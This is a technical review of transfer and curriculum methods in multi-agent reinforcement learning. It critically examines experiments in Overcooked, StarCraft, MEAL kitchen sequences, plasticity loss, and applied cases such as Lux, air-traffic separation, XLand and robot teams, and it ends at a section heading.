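Many algorithms choose training tasks by regret, the gap between the best possible return on a task and the current policy's return. Because the best possible return is unknown, they estimate the gap from the critic's errors. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha et al., 2025) argues that regret suits competitive games but not cooperation, and uses the return itself. Its method trains one cook on 6,000 generated Overcooked kitchens, with earlier frozen copies of itself as partners. For each partner, it stores the kitchens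 where the pair scored lowest. It then selects the partner with the lowest recorded score and replays that partner's difficult kitchens most often, mixed with kitchens that are new to the pair.

You et al. tested the cook in five unseen kitchens alongside a program that imitates human play. It scored higher in all five than agents from two regret-based methods and from training on random kitchens. Switching one regret-based method to returns also raised its scores. When separately trained agents were paired with each other, the two regret-based methods did worse than training on random kitchens. A likely reason is that one method's regret-based store gradually filled with easy kitchens, while the return-based store filled with very hard ones.

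In a test with 20 people, the new method scored highest in four of the five kitchens but not in the hardest. You and colleagues acknowledge that a low return can also mean a kitchen is too hard to learn from, a problem PORTAL avoids by limiting difficulty. You and colleagues used only three seeds. Their study included neither fine-tuning nor a team trained from scratch on each test kitchen, so it compares curricula with one another but can't show how many steps any of them saves.

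### Choosing StarCraft maps from video

Pantè and colleagues apply the same open-ended approach to SMAC, choosing training tasks without information about which maps the test will use. Their method, VIP (Visual Inspection of Policies), replaces numerical scores with video. MAPPO trains a team on one map for 10M steps. A program then records a battle lasting a few seconds and gives the video, the win rate and a list of earlier tasks to VideoLLaMa2-7B, a small model that accepts video and text. VIP prompts the model for an interesting next task that is not too far beyond the team's ability. The model answers in free text and sometimes names a task that doesn't exist, so a matching program converts the answer to the nearest valid combination of map and difficulty level.

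The curriculum could choose from 12 maps and ten difficulty levels of the scripted enemy. It ran for 16 stages, or 160M steps, and the video model took about 1% of the computing time. Pantè and colleagues then fine-tuned the final team for another 10M steps on each of three maps that no curriculum had included. They used zero-padding so that one network could handle every map, and they used the same default training settings for every method.

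The baselines include MAPPO trained from scratch for 10M steps on each test map, a curriculum of random tasks, and a version of VIP that receives only the text. Two other baselines use prioritised level replay (PLR), which replays tasks with high estimated regret. The table gives final win rates with 95% intervals over five seeds.

| Method | 10m_vs_11m | 3s_vs_4z | 3s5z |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO from scratch | 0.40 ± 0.36 | 0.04 ± 0.00 | 0.16 ± 0.36 |
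| Random curriculum | 0.49 ± 0.14 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.59 ± 0.09 |
| VIP without video | 0.51 ± 0.18 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.21 ± 0.30 |
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| VIP | 0.53 ± 0.22 | 0.84 ± 0.16 | 0.76 ± 0.20 |

VIP's advantage varies widely across the three maps. On 10m_vs_11m, it is indistinguishable from training first on random tasks and only slightly better than training from scratch. On 3s5z, random tasks raise the win rate from 0.16 to 0.59, so most of the gain there comes simply from having trained on other maps. The choice of tasks clearly decides the result only on 3s_vs_4z.

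VIP did best on 3s_vs_4z and 3s5z, which closely resemble some of its training maps. In the one VIP curriculum that Pantè and colleagues print in full, eight of the 16 stages use 3s_vs_3z or 3s_vs_5z, which differ from 3s_vs_4z by one Zealot. Another six use 3s5z_vs_3s6z, which is 3s5z with one extra enemy. This is good evidence that a curriculum can prepare a team for a very similar map, but it provides little evidence about less similar ones. Similarity to the training maps didn't fully explain the results, though. About 70% of the random curricula's tasks used Marines, whereas only the first task in VIP's curriculum did, yet the two methods finished with almost equal results on 10m_vs_11m, the only test map with Marines.

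The text-only version also trained on 3s_vs_3z and 3s_vs_5z, but its curriculum kept moving between the harder map and easier ones, and its team never progressed beyond running away from the Zealots. With video, VIP stayed on 3s_vs_5z when the team was winning only about 10% of battles but had begun to "kite", which means shooting, stepping back out of reach and shooting again. Another 10M steps raised the win rate to about 50%. In a second example, more training on the same task raised a team's win rate from 0% to about 80%.

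Pantè and colleagues conclude that progress can be seen in video when it does not show up in the win rate. However, both decisions went against the prompt's instructions not to repeat a task and to choose something easier or different when the win rate was below 30%. A simple rule such as "train for 20M steps on each hard map" might have worked equally well, but the experiment did not include one as a control.

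PLR did worse than training from scratch on every test map, despite the extra training. In one of its curricula, 14 of 19 stages used the same task, two Marines against one Zealot. The gap was largest on 10m_vs_11m, where teams trained from scratch won 40% of battles and PLR teams won 4% or fewer. The interval for the teams trained from scratch is wide, but a long curriculum of unsuitable tasks seems to have made the PLR teams worse at learning this map.

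Fine-tuning on maps that had appeared in the curricula gave a similar ranking. VIP reached 1.00 on 3s_vs_3z, compared with 0.67 for training from scratch. It reached 0.34 on 3s_vs_5z, where every other method ended at zero or had never trained on the map.

The baseline trained from scratch is weak compared with those in other experiments. On 3s_vs_4z, MAPPO won only 4% of battles after 10M steps here, but it won 95% in the ASALT experiments, and in the M3 experiments it needed about 1M steps to reach a reward of 18. This may be because Pantè and colleagues used default training settings, padded every observation to the size of 27m_vs_30m, and set the enemy to level 5, which they found harder for MAPPO than the usual level 7.

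They also ran MAPPO from scratch with the best settings that earlier researchers had found for each map. Without a curriculum, this tuned version beat VIP on 10m_vs_11m and 3s_vs_4z. On 3s5z the two reached similar win rates, but VIP got there faster.

The original search for those settings covered about 1,700 combinations at 10M steps each, or 1.7 × 10¹⁰ steps per map, roughly a hundred times the 1.6 × 10⁸ steps of the entire VIP curriculum. Pantè and colleagues reasonably argue that a method that doesn't know its target in advance can't search this way. But the settings are already published, so anyone who needs a team for one of these maps can use them and train for 10M steps.

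A fairer comparison would give fine-tuning and training from scratch the same total number of steps. VIP's curriculum took 160M steps and fine-tuning added 10M per map, for a total of 170M for one map or 190M for all three, while no scratch run in the study received more than 10M. The 160M steps could instead have gone to one longer scratch run, or to 16 runs on one map with different settings. Fine-tuning clearly beat the default scratch runs on two maps, but the study tried neither alternative, so it is unknown whether the curriculum was a better use of those steps.

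## Experiments on long sequences of maps

In a continual-learning experiment, a team trains on the first map, carries its weights to the second, trains there, and so on. Every map is a target, whereas the earlier stages of a curriculum are only preparation for its final map. For each map, the experimenters also train a network from scratch on that map alone. They calculate forward transfer for each map and average it over the series. They also keep testing the team on its old maps to measure what it has forgotten.

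Training on a long sequence of maps largely resolves the question of how to count the steps spent on source maps. Training on twenty maps in a row takes as many steps as twenty separate runs of the same length. If someone needs a policy for every map, then every map is a target, and the comparison includes all the training steps.

### Twenty kitchens in a row

The largest experiments of this kind use MEAL, a benchmark of generated Overcooked kitchens that Tomilin and colleagues released in 2025 and revised in June 2026. Two cooks train with IPPO for 100M steps in each kitchen, usually in a sequence of 20 kitchens of the same difficulty, with five seeds. Training runs 2,048 copies of a kitchen at once and updates the network after every 400 steps in each copy, so 100M steps gives only 122 rounds of updates. A sequence of 100 kitchens, or 10 billion steps, takes about four hours on one GPU.

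The network has a shared part used in every kitchen and a separate output layer for each kitchen. When Tomilin and colleagues removed the separate output layers, final scores fell to about a third for all three methods they tried. But with separate layers, the cooks start each new kitchen with an untrained output layer and move more or less at random, which rules out a jumpstart. MEAL therefore tests whether the shared part helps the cooks learn faster. A team that kept its whole policy might do better or worse.

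Plain fine-tuning just carries on training and does nothing to protect old skills. Four of the other methods show the main ways of protecting them:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered in earlier kitchens. The penalty is (λ/2) Σₜ Σᵢ Fₜᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ₜᵢ)², where θ*ₜᵢ is the value of weight i at the end of kitchen t and Fₜᵢ estimates how much the policy for that kitchen depends on it.
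- Online EWC replaces the growing sum with one running estimate. After each kitchen, it multiplies the old F by 0.9 and adds the new one, so old kitchens gradually lose their hold.
- AGEM stores 100,000 moments of old play. At each update, it works out which direction would improve the policy on a sample of 1,024 of them, and if the new update points against that direction, it removes the conflicting part.
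- PackNet keeps the most important weights after each kitchen, freezes them, and frees the rest for later kitchens, which can use the frozen weights but can't change them.

The score in the table is the number of soups delivered at the end of the sequence, divided by the number one ideal cook could deliver and averaged over all 20 kitchens. Forgetting is the average relative drop in each kitchen's score since training there ended, with early drops counting more. It ranges from 0 (nothing forgotten) to 1 (everything forgotten).

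| Method | Final score, Level 1 | Final score, Level 3 | Forgetting, Level 1 | Forward transfer, Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.70 | −0.32 | −0.36 | −0.59 |
| EWC | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.02 | −0.58 | −0.61 | −0.71 |
| Online EWC | 1.61 | 1.13 | 0.00 | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.39 |
| AGEM | 1.17 | 0.76 | 0.41 | +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| PackNet | 1.75 | 1.29 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.21 | −0.33 |

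PackNet has the highest final score on every level. It forgets nothing, because later training can't change its frozen weights, whereas fine-tuning forgets almost everything. Forgetting is a minor problem for someone who only wants to learn new maps faster, because they can save a copy of the network after each map. Forward transfer is the relevant measure for choosing between reusing old weights and training from scratch.

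### Reading the forward-transfer scores

At face value, fine-tuned networks learned new kitchens more slowly at every level than networks trained from scratch, and only AGEM learned them about as fast as training from scratch. But the formula gives the wrong sign wherever the AUC of the team trained from scratch is above 1.

MEAL's scoring method makes results above 1 likely. For each kitchen, the program estimates how long one cook needs per soup by adding the walking time, the cooking time (20 steps) and the time for picking things up and putting them down (18 steps). If the onions, plates and delivery counter are each two tiles from the pot, walking takes 14 steps and the whole soup takes 52, so one cook could deliver seven soups in 400 steps. Two cooks who deliver 12 would score 12/7, or 1.71. Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation ignores cooperation, and the paper describes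 no cap on the scores.

Tomilin and colleagues' published results are inconsistent. Their learning curves show PackNet ahead of teams trained from scratch, an advantage they attribute to training in earlier kitchens, but PackNet's forward transfer on Level 1 is −0.05. EWC's forward transfer on Level 1 is −0.58 in the main results and +0.20 in two appendix tables, although its final scores are similar in both places (1.00 and 0.90).

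EWC makes a rough check possible. It hardly forgets, so its final score is close to its score at the end of training in each kitchen, and its average during training should be no higher than that. On Level 3, the final score is 0.62 and the forward transfer −0.71. If all kitchens were alike, the scratch team's AUC would be the b that solves

(0.62 − b) / (1 − b) = −0.71,

which is 0.78. If EWC's average during training was below 0.62, b is lower still. The baseline on Level 3 therefore seems to be below 1, which means that the signs there are right and that earlier kitchens really did slow the teams down. With b = 0.78, the −0.59 for fine-tuning corresponds to an AUC of 0.65, or 17% less than from scratch. With a lower b, the loss would be larger.

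On Levels 1 and 2, the same calculation gives upper limits of 1.00 and 0.99, and the formula breaks down at 1. The baseline is probably above 1 in some kitchens and below 1 in others, so the average probably mixes scores that have the correct sign with scores whose sign is reversed. AGEM's score near zero could mean that it learned about as fast as a fresh network, or that gains and losses cancelled out. The raw areas under the curves would show which explanation is correct.

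The results for larger teams have the same problem. With Online EWC on Level 1, forward transfer was −0.08 for one cook, −0.21 for two, −0.35 for three, −0.46 for four and −0.48 for five. A change in the scratch baseline alone can produce such a trend, even if transfer does not worsen as the team grows. For example, a team whose AUC is always 10% below that of the scratch team would score −0.1 if the scratch AUC is 0.5 and −0.4 if it is 0.8. On Level 2, there was no steady trend beyond two cooks.

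Final scores are easier to interpret. They peaked at two cooks on Level 1 and three on Level 2, and with a fourth cook on Level 2, forgetting jumped from 0.10 to 0.82. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that continual learning gets harder with every added agent, which is too strong, since two cooks scored higher and forgot less than one on both levels. Some of the later decline may also be plain crowding, which would affect a fresh team of five just as much. They found similar declines in SMAX, a fast re-creation of SMAC, where the average share of enemies destroyed fell from 0.57 with five units to 0.39 with eight. (The forgetting scores reported for SMAX, 1.33 to 1.71, can't come from the published formula, which has a maximum of 1.)

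One comparison in the study does not use the formula. Tomilin and colleagues trained one team on five easy kitchens, then five medium ones, then five hard ones, and trained another on hard kitchens throughout. On the last five kitchens, the first team scored 0.65 and the second 0.33. The 95% intervals overlap (±0.18 and ±0.24), so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the result suggests that ten easier kitchens can prepare a team for hard ones better than ten hard kitchens can. A likely reason is that a team that rarely delivers a soup learns little it can reuse. Starting with easy kitchens made no clear difference on medium ones.

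In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the order of tasks also mattered for a single agent learning to park a car. Practice at perpendicular parking seemed to help with diagonal parking, but the agent reached lower success rates on the other manoeuvres when it had to attempt parallel parking first. The paper tentatively suggests that this attempt left a bias that made later tasks harder to learn.

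### What changes over 100 kitchens

EWC and Online EWC score about the same after 10 kitchens but very differently after 100. On Level 1, EWC's final score was 1.60 after 10 kitchens and 0.23 after 100, while Online EWC's was 1.55 and 1.45. EWC adds a new penalty on changes to the shared weights after every kitchen, so by the hundredth it has 99 penalties and the network can barely change. With Online EWC's decay of 0.9, the accumulated penalty never exceeds about ten kitchens' worth. Most earlier benchmarks use sequences of 5 to 15 tasks, so their rankings of methods may not hold for longer sequences.

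This stiffness also matters for a single transfer, because several methods in earlier sections penalise moving away from the old policy. As EWC shows, such a penalty can help at first but become the main obstacle once the new map requires different behaviour.

A team can also keep a stable score while changing how it works. Tomilin and colleagues measured how much the two cooks' choices of action differed, as a sign of how they divide the work. On Level 1, EWC's forgetting score was 0.01 for soups but 0.58 for this difference, using the same formula. The cooks kept delivering soup but changed who did what. That may be harmless, since many divisions of labour work equally well, but it matters if one cook later has to work with somebody who expects the old arrangement.

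### A sequence of partners

The environment can also stay the same while the partner changes. *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning* (2021) tested this in the cooperative card game Hanabi and found that agents trained on a sequence of partners coordinated well with unfamiliar ones.

In MEAL's version, one cook trains with eight fixed partners in turn, for 100M steps each, in four of the standard Overcooked kitchens. The first three partners come from a method that deliberately produces incompatible styles of play. The fourth is a planning program that imitates a person. The last four, in order, handle only onions, handle only plates, move at random and stand still.

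Fine-tuning, Online EWC and Online MAS (a method similar to EWC that judges a weight's importance by its effect on the network's output) all learned to play with each new partner, and reached similar peak scores in Coordination Ring, a kitchen built around a narrow loop. Fine-tuning lost its coordination with a partner almost as soon as the next one arrived, while the other two kept much of it. Keeping that earlier coordination didn't stop the cook from adapting to a new partner. Whether it made adaptation faster is unclear, because the reported comparison doesn't include a cook trained from scratch for each partner.

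### Networks that stop learning

A previously trained network can be a poor starting point because its learned behavior is wrong for the new environment, and also because it has become less able to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. The simplest way to detect loss of plasticity is to train a network again on a task it has already learned and check whether it learns the task as well the second time.

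Tomilin and colleagues trained a team by plain fine-tuning on a sequence of ten Level 1 kitchens, going through the sequence up to ten times. They measured the loss as 1 − AUC_later/AUC_first, which avoids the sign problem because it does not use a ceiling. They also counted dormant neurons, which are units whose average activity is at most 1% of the average for their layer.

| Passes through the ten kitchens | Loss of area under the curve | Final level relative to the first pass | Dormant neurons |
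|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 40.8% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 42.8% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 50.9% |

Averaged over the repeated passes, the team collected about a fifth less reward while relearning kitchens it had already mastered, and its final level was about a tenth lower. It lost almost nothing in two of the ten kitchens but never got back to its first score in four others. The decline is modest given that the longest run took 10 billion steps, and Tomilin and colleagues suspect that the separate output layers limited it.

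Dormant neurons don't explain the decline very well. Most of the decline had appeared by the third pass, when the share of dormant neurons had risen by only two percentage points. That share then rose by another eight points while the decline barely grew. Two-fifths of the neurons were already dormant after one pass.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026; not the Liu whose group built HiSSD) propose a different cause in *Stagnant Neuron*. They call a neuron stagnant if the size of its gradient divided by the size of its incoming weights is less than a quarter of the layer's average. Such a neuron may be quite active, but its weights have grown so large that each update hardly changes them. In QMIX and related methods, these neurons were concentrated in the mixing network, and a neuron that became stagnant usually stayed that way.

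Liu and colleagues ran their tests on a version of SMACv2 in which five units fight five and both sides' unit types change on a schedule, typically every 500,000 steps. The Protoss sequence, for example, goes from all Stalkers to all Zealots to all Colossi (large, long-range walkers) and back. When the team returned to an earlier battle, it won less often than a team trained for the same time without task changes. They stress that extra practice didn't fix this. In a small matrix game, QMIX learned five payoff tables in turn and then returned to the first. Its estimates settled at a much larger error than on the first visit, with large weights and near-zero gradients.

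This is the clearest evidence here that a trained team can be a worse starting point than random weights, even for a task that the team once played well. The test is severe, however, because the best pair of actions in the matrix game moves to a different corner or to the centre each time, surrounded by heavy penalties, so each table contradicts the previous one. Most of the fine-tuning experiments in earlier sections transferred a team only once, between similar maps. Stagnant neurons also built up in QMIX during ordinary training on a single map, 3s_vs_5z, so a long source run could do some damage by itself. That experiment doesn't show how much the damage would slow a later transfer.

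Teams may have more trouble than single agents. *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation* (2026), a paper on drones that provide emergency communications, lists several possible failure modes: teammates who are still learning destabilise the updates, teams can overfit to their earliest conventions, and agents that share one network can interfere with each other's learning. The paper doesn't isolate these experimentally.

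### Restoring the ability to learn

The crudest remedy is to reset some layers to random weights and keep the rest. Uchendu and colleagues found that a fresh critic made a trained policy worse, so resetting a critic or mixing network may do harm even though the team doesn't use either during play. Liu and colleagues report that resetting the network's last layer reduced the number of stagnant neurons, but also erased useful knowledge and led to slow learning after each change of task.

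The paper's own method, KNIFE, is designed to add capacity without changing what the network computes. Every 200,000 steps, it replaces each stagnant neuron with three: a frozen copy of the old neuron, a new trainable neuron, and a frozen copy of the new one with the sign of its output reversed. If the old neuron contributes 0.8 to the next layer and the new one contributes 0.3, the third contributes −0.3 and the total stays at 0.8. Training changes only the second neuron, so if its contribution grows to 0.5, the total becomes 1.0. KNIFE does the same to neurons that change unusually fast, and gradually shrinks the frozen parts until it can remove them.

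KNIFE had the highest win rates among the plasticity methods tested with QMIX, including on sequences such as 3m, 5m and 8m. ReDo resets dormant neurons, while ReBorn alters their weights. KNIFE also works with algorithms other than QMIX. The table gives win rates over a sequence of tasks, with five seeds and 95% intervals.

| Algorithm | No remedy | With ReDo | With ReBorn | With KNIFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
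| MAPPO | 18.8% ± 2.6 | 20.3% ± 4.3 | 17.6% ± 0.9 | 25.4% ± 2.7 |
| MADDPG | 20.1% ± 2.7 | 10.5% ± 5.3 | 29.2% ± 2.3 | 34.6% ± 3.1 |

ReDo halved MADDPG's win rate, so resetting the wrong neurons can be worse than resetting none. The gain for MAPPO is small. The table shows that KNIFE improves the old network, which is a poor starting point, but it doesn't include teams trained from scratch on each task, so it can't show whether the improved network is better than a new one.

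Single-agent studies give further reasons for caution. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated control tasks with added noise. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as observations became noisier. But resets combined with layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer, did worse than resets alone at every noise level. Most of the plasticity loss happened early in training, and unstable value estimates were the main cause of failure in the hardest settings. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the randomness of a PPO policy significantly affected plasticity loss, and noted that researchers still haven't clearly identified the causes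 of that loss.

Another approach is to reuse what was learned on earlier tasks only where the new task resembles them. In *Offline Multi-agent Continual Cooperation via Skill Partition and Reuse*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train on recorded play, one task at a time. If a density estimator judges that the recorded situations in a new task look like those of an earlier one, the new task reuses the earlier task's output layers. Otherwise it gets new ones. Old skills also guide the learning of new ones, with more weight in situations that resemble those they came from. Xiao and colleagues report better forward transfer than the methods they compared against, measured as the plain area between the learning curve and the curve for training from scratch. The method in *From General Relation Patterns to Task-Specific Decision-Making in Continual Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) learns general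 patterns in how units relate to one another, which tasks share, and uses a second network to generate the decision-making part for each task.

Someone transferring one trained team to one new map may not need these methods. A simpler precaution is to save copies of the weights at several points during source training. If long training has made the final copy less able to learn, an earlier one may learn the new map faster, even though it plays the old map less well. A short trial of each copy on the new map would show which to continue training.

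## Single transfers reported in larger projects and applied work

Some evidence comes from projects that reused a trained policy while building, for example, a strong game player or a system for keeping aircraft apart. These case reports each describe one transfer, usually with one source, one target and one run from scratch for comparison. The tasks are often larger or closer to real use than a StarCraft battle, but the comparisons have far fewer controls than those in the earlier studies, which set out to measure transfer or compare training methods.

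### Lux: from small maps to large ones

In *Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained a policy for the game Lux on 12×12 maps and moved it to 32×32 maps. Two teams play Lux on a square grid. Their workers gather wood, coal and uranium, build city tiles and burn fuel to survive the nights, and the team with more city tiles after 360 turns wins. Each team starts with one worker and one city tile but can grow to about 1,000 units on a 32×32 map.

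The network can process both map sizes because it is convolutional. One central policy takes the whole map as input, applies the same small filters around every cell, and outputs action scores for each cell. The critic averages its features over the map, so its output layer also keeps its shape. But one input, the number of city tiles divided by 100, cannot exceed 1.44 on a 12×12 map and can reach about 10 on a 32×32 map, far above any value in training.

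The policy kept its basic skills when run unchanged on the large maps. Workers still collected fuel, supplied their cities and built around forests to protect them. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy and measured its win rate against Toad Brigade, the winning entry in a public Lux competition. The fine-tuned policy won 90% of games after about 1M episodes, while a policy trained from scratch on large maps won 20% after 1.6M.

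The paper gives inconsistent lengths for fine-tuning: about 1M episodes in one passage, 1.8M in another, and 1M steps in a figure caption. The unit is probably episodes, since the same caption counts the scratch run in episodes and 1M steps would be fewer than 3,000 full games. If 1.8M is right, the transferred policy had slightly more practice on large maps than the scratch policy. That wouldn't explain a gap of 70 points, but it makes the speed-up harder to quantify.

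Chen and colleagues argue that pretraining on small maps also saves hours, because simulation is 2.5 times slower on the large maps and network updates are five times slower. That depends on how long the small-map training took, which they don't report for this test. They do say that agents began to coordinate in groups after around 5M episodes. If the source policy trained for that long on small maps, its training took as much time as 1M to 2M episodes on large ones, and the whole procedure took the equivalent of 2M to 3.8M. The scratch run stopped at 1.6M, so its performance after the same amount of training time is unknown.

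The rewards also complicate the comparison. Training in Lux starts with frequent rewards for building and gathering, moves to a reward at the end of the game that grows with the lead in city tiles, and finishes with a plain win or loss. On small maps, a policy trained only on wins and losses won almost no games, one that stayed in the first stage levelled off at about 50%, and one that completed all three stages passed 90%. The source policy had presumably completed them before it was moved to large maps. A policy trained from scratch has to go through them on large maps, so its 20% may partly reflect how far through the stages it had got.

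### Air traffic: a target that contains the source

*A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Brittain, Yang and Wei, 2020) reports a much larger speed-up. In its simulator, each aircraft is an agent that chooses every 12 seconds whether to slow down, hold its speed or speed up, and is penalised for coming within 3 nautical miles of another aircraft. All aircraft share one policy, which uses attention to handle any number of neighbours. Each episode has 30 aircraft, and the score is the number that leave the sector without a conflict.

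Three sectors, A, B and C, were designed with different crossing routes. The transfer target, D, uses one of the three, chosen at random for each episode. The transferred policy came from C.

| Training run | Episodes to convergence |
|---|---|
| A, from scratch | 3,994 |
| B, from scratch | 17,390 |
| C, from scratch | 68,912 |
| D, from scratch | 37,172 |
| D, starting from the policy for C | 908 |

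In the weak sense, which leaves out training on C, transfer was 41 times faster than training on D directly. With training on C included, transfer took 69,820 episodes, nearly twice as many as direct training. By the break-even formula, training on C would save episodes overall from the second target of this kind.

A third of the episodes on D come from sector C, where the transferred policy was first trained, so it had already learned part of the task. This overlap doesn't fully explain the result, because the policy flew only about 600 episodes in sectors A and B, which took more than 21,000 to learn separately. It had probably learned a rule for keeping aircraft apart that worked almost unchanged on the other routes. The learning curve, which starts high, dips slightly and recovers, fits this explanation. Testing the policy from C on A and B alone, before any further training, would have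 shown whether it was right.

The step counts are also noisier than they look. Brittain and colleagues define convergence as the first time the average score over 150 episodes equals the best possible score. Since no episode can score above 30, this requires 150 perfect episodes in a row. A policy that slips in one episode out of 50 has about a 5% chance of completing any given 150 without a slip. Only about 50 of every 150 episodes on D come from C, so if the policy slips only on C, the chance rises to 36%. This may be why D took fewer episodes to converge than C alone, even though it includes C. Brittain and colleagues suggest that the easier sectors act as a curriculum and that variety prevents overfitting. The table gives one number per case and no spread, so it can't show which explanation is right.

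Even the saving in time is uncertain. The paper gives 15 to 20 minutes for 908 episodes, but it also says that 100,000 episodes take three to five hours, and at that rate 908 episodes would take two or three minutes. The scratch run on D took somewhere between one and 14 hours, depending on which figure is right.

Brittain and colleagues also ran their trained policies with 10 to 100 aircraft and saw no loss in performance. But the aircraft arrived at the same intervals, so adding more made the episode longer without making the airspace more crowded.

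### XLand: half an hour of practice after 200 billion steps

DeepMind's XLand is a 3D world in which a task combines a landscape, a game and some other players. The game might be to put a black pyramid on an orange floor, or to stay in sight of an opponent. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind trained five generations of agents on generated tasks, then fine-tuned the best agent on several hand-made tasks it had not trained on. Each fine-tuning run took 100M steps, or about 30 minutes.

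This is the best controlled of the three game and simulation cases because it compares agents trained from scratch, a pretrained agent and a fine-tuned agent on the same tasks. Agents trained from scratch for 100M steps reached 9% of the best possible reward, the pretrained agent reached 39% with no practice, and the fine-tuned agent reached 77%. These figures are lower bounds because the calculation assumes a perfect agent would collect a reward in every one of the 900 steps. Fine-tuning improved the reward on every task shown.

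The paper also gives the average improvement from fine-tuning as 340%, although going from 39% to 77% is only a doubling. The 340% is presumably an average of the percentage improvements on each task, which can be very large where the agent scored almost nothing without fine-tuning.

In one of those tasks, the agent has to lead another player, who follows it around, onto a particular floor. The pretrained agent never earned a reward there without practice, but after 30 minutes of practice it had learned to coax the follower to the right place. Pretraining was a useful starting point despite the zero-shot score of zero, as it was on the StarCraft maps where MATTAR won almost no battles before fine-tuning.

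DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the last generation had 200 billion steps of source training, 2,000 times the number used for fine-tuning. At the reported speed of 50,000 steps a second, that is about 46 days on eight of Google's TPU processors for each agent. If a hand-made task took 2 billion steps to learn from scratch, transfer would save steps overall only from the 106th task onward. DeepMind wanted a general agent anyway, but a group that copied the approach for a few new tasks would have to include the source training when comparing transfer with training from scratch.

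The scratch baseline was also at a disadvantage. Rewards in XLand are rare, and in the project's own ablations agents learned no meaningful policy without two aids, a filter that picks tasks of suitable difficulty and an exploration reward for reaching a goal and then undoing it. Fine-tuning used a plain set-up without the filter, and the scratch runs apparently did the same, so they lacked the aids that had made the source training possible. DeepMind's announcement says that agents trained from scratch "cannot learn these tasks at all", but the paper says only that they failed on most of the tasks within 100M steps.

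XLand also provides little evidence about teams. The other players in the source training were idle, random or copied from earlier generations, and their policies stayed fixed while the agent learned. The results show one agent adapting to new games alongside other players, but not whether several agents could transfer their coordination, which is the harder part of multi-agent transfer.

### Traffic lights and warehouses

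Few applied studies compare a transferred policy with one trained on the target environment, but one study of traffic signals does. It builds on *max-pressure* control, a standard rule that gives the green light to the traffic with the largest difference between the queue before the junction and the queue after it. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses a learned policy at each junction to set the balance between two versions of this rule. The paper takes a policy trained on the road network of Qinzhou, a Chinese city, and runs it unchanged in a simulation of Lianyungang. The transferred policy had 2.4% higher average delay, 0.5% lower average speed and about 0.2% lower throughput than a policy trained on Lianyungang.

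Those losses are small for a city that would rather not train a new policy, but the design makes small losses likely. Every junction shares the policy, which observes only local traffic and outputs a single number, so it has no road layout to memorise. The max-pressure rules also determine most of the controller's behaviour, which would remain sensible even with a badly chosen balance. A useful control would be a fixed balance with no learning. If that also came within a few per cent of the retrained policy, the result would be evidence for the rules more than for transfer.

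Studies in simulated warehouses often compare pretrained methods with each other. *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains robots for 10M steps and then fine-tunes them on ten batches of experience in altered warehouses. This can show which method adapts best, but ten batches would be far too few to tell whether any of them beats a team trained from scratch in the long run. One alteration adds delivery points, which the paper calls a beneficial change, so a team may score higher there because the new warehouse is easier.

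### From simulation to real robots

Training a robot team from scratch on hardware is slow and wears out the machines, so researchers seldom have that baseline and instead compare ways of training policies before transfer. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained some drones by racing them against each other with a reward for winning, and others alone with a reward for progress along the course. Both kinds used the same simulator, randomisation and hardware. The policies trained in competition transferred more reliably to real drones. This is decent evidence about which source training to choose, but not about how much real flying either kind saved. The same goes for the 20% gain that Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, report for a new way of choosing starting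 states in simulation.

*Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) comes closer to a comparison with training from scratch. It trains a football strategy for a team of four-legged robots on top of skills they have already learned. When the robots had learned only walking, or only walking and dribbling, training varied more between runs, and with some random seeds the team never found an effective strategy. More pretrained skills therefore made learning more reliable. A team with none would probably do worse still, but the experiment didn't test one.

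Continued training on hardware can also fail because the critic has not yet adjusted to the new data, a problem that came up in the StarCraft experiments. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) covers more than 100 runs with a robot arm, a walking robot and a racing car, each learning alone. It attributes the failure of naive fine-tuning to the critic's errors on real-world data, which make a good policy worse. The remedy is to keep the stored experience from simulation, update the policy less often and in smaller steps than the critic, and restore the optimiser's internal state. Nesterova and colleagues similarly froze the MARL-GPT policy until a new critic had adjusted.

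*Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* reports a simulated case in which teams that began with copied policies earned negative rewards at first, because the researchers had reset exploration so that every action was random. The same teams went on to need up to 90% fewer episodes than training from scratch. Jumpstart, which measures initial performance, therefore did not show the benefit of the copied policies.

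### Why these reports lean towards success

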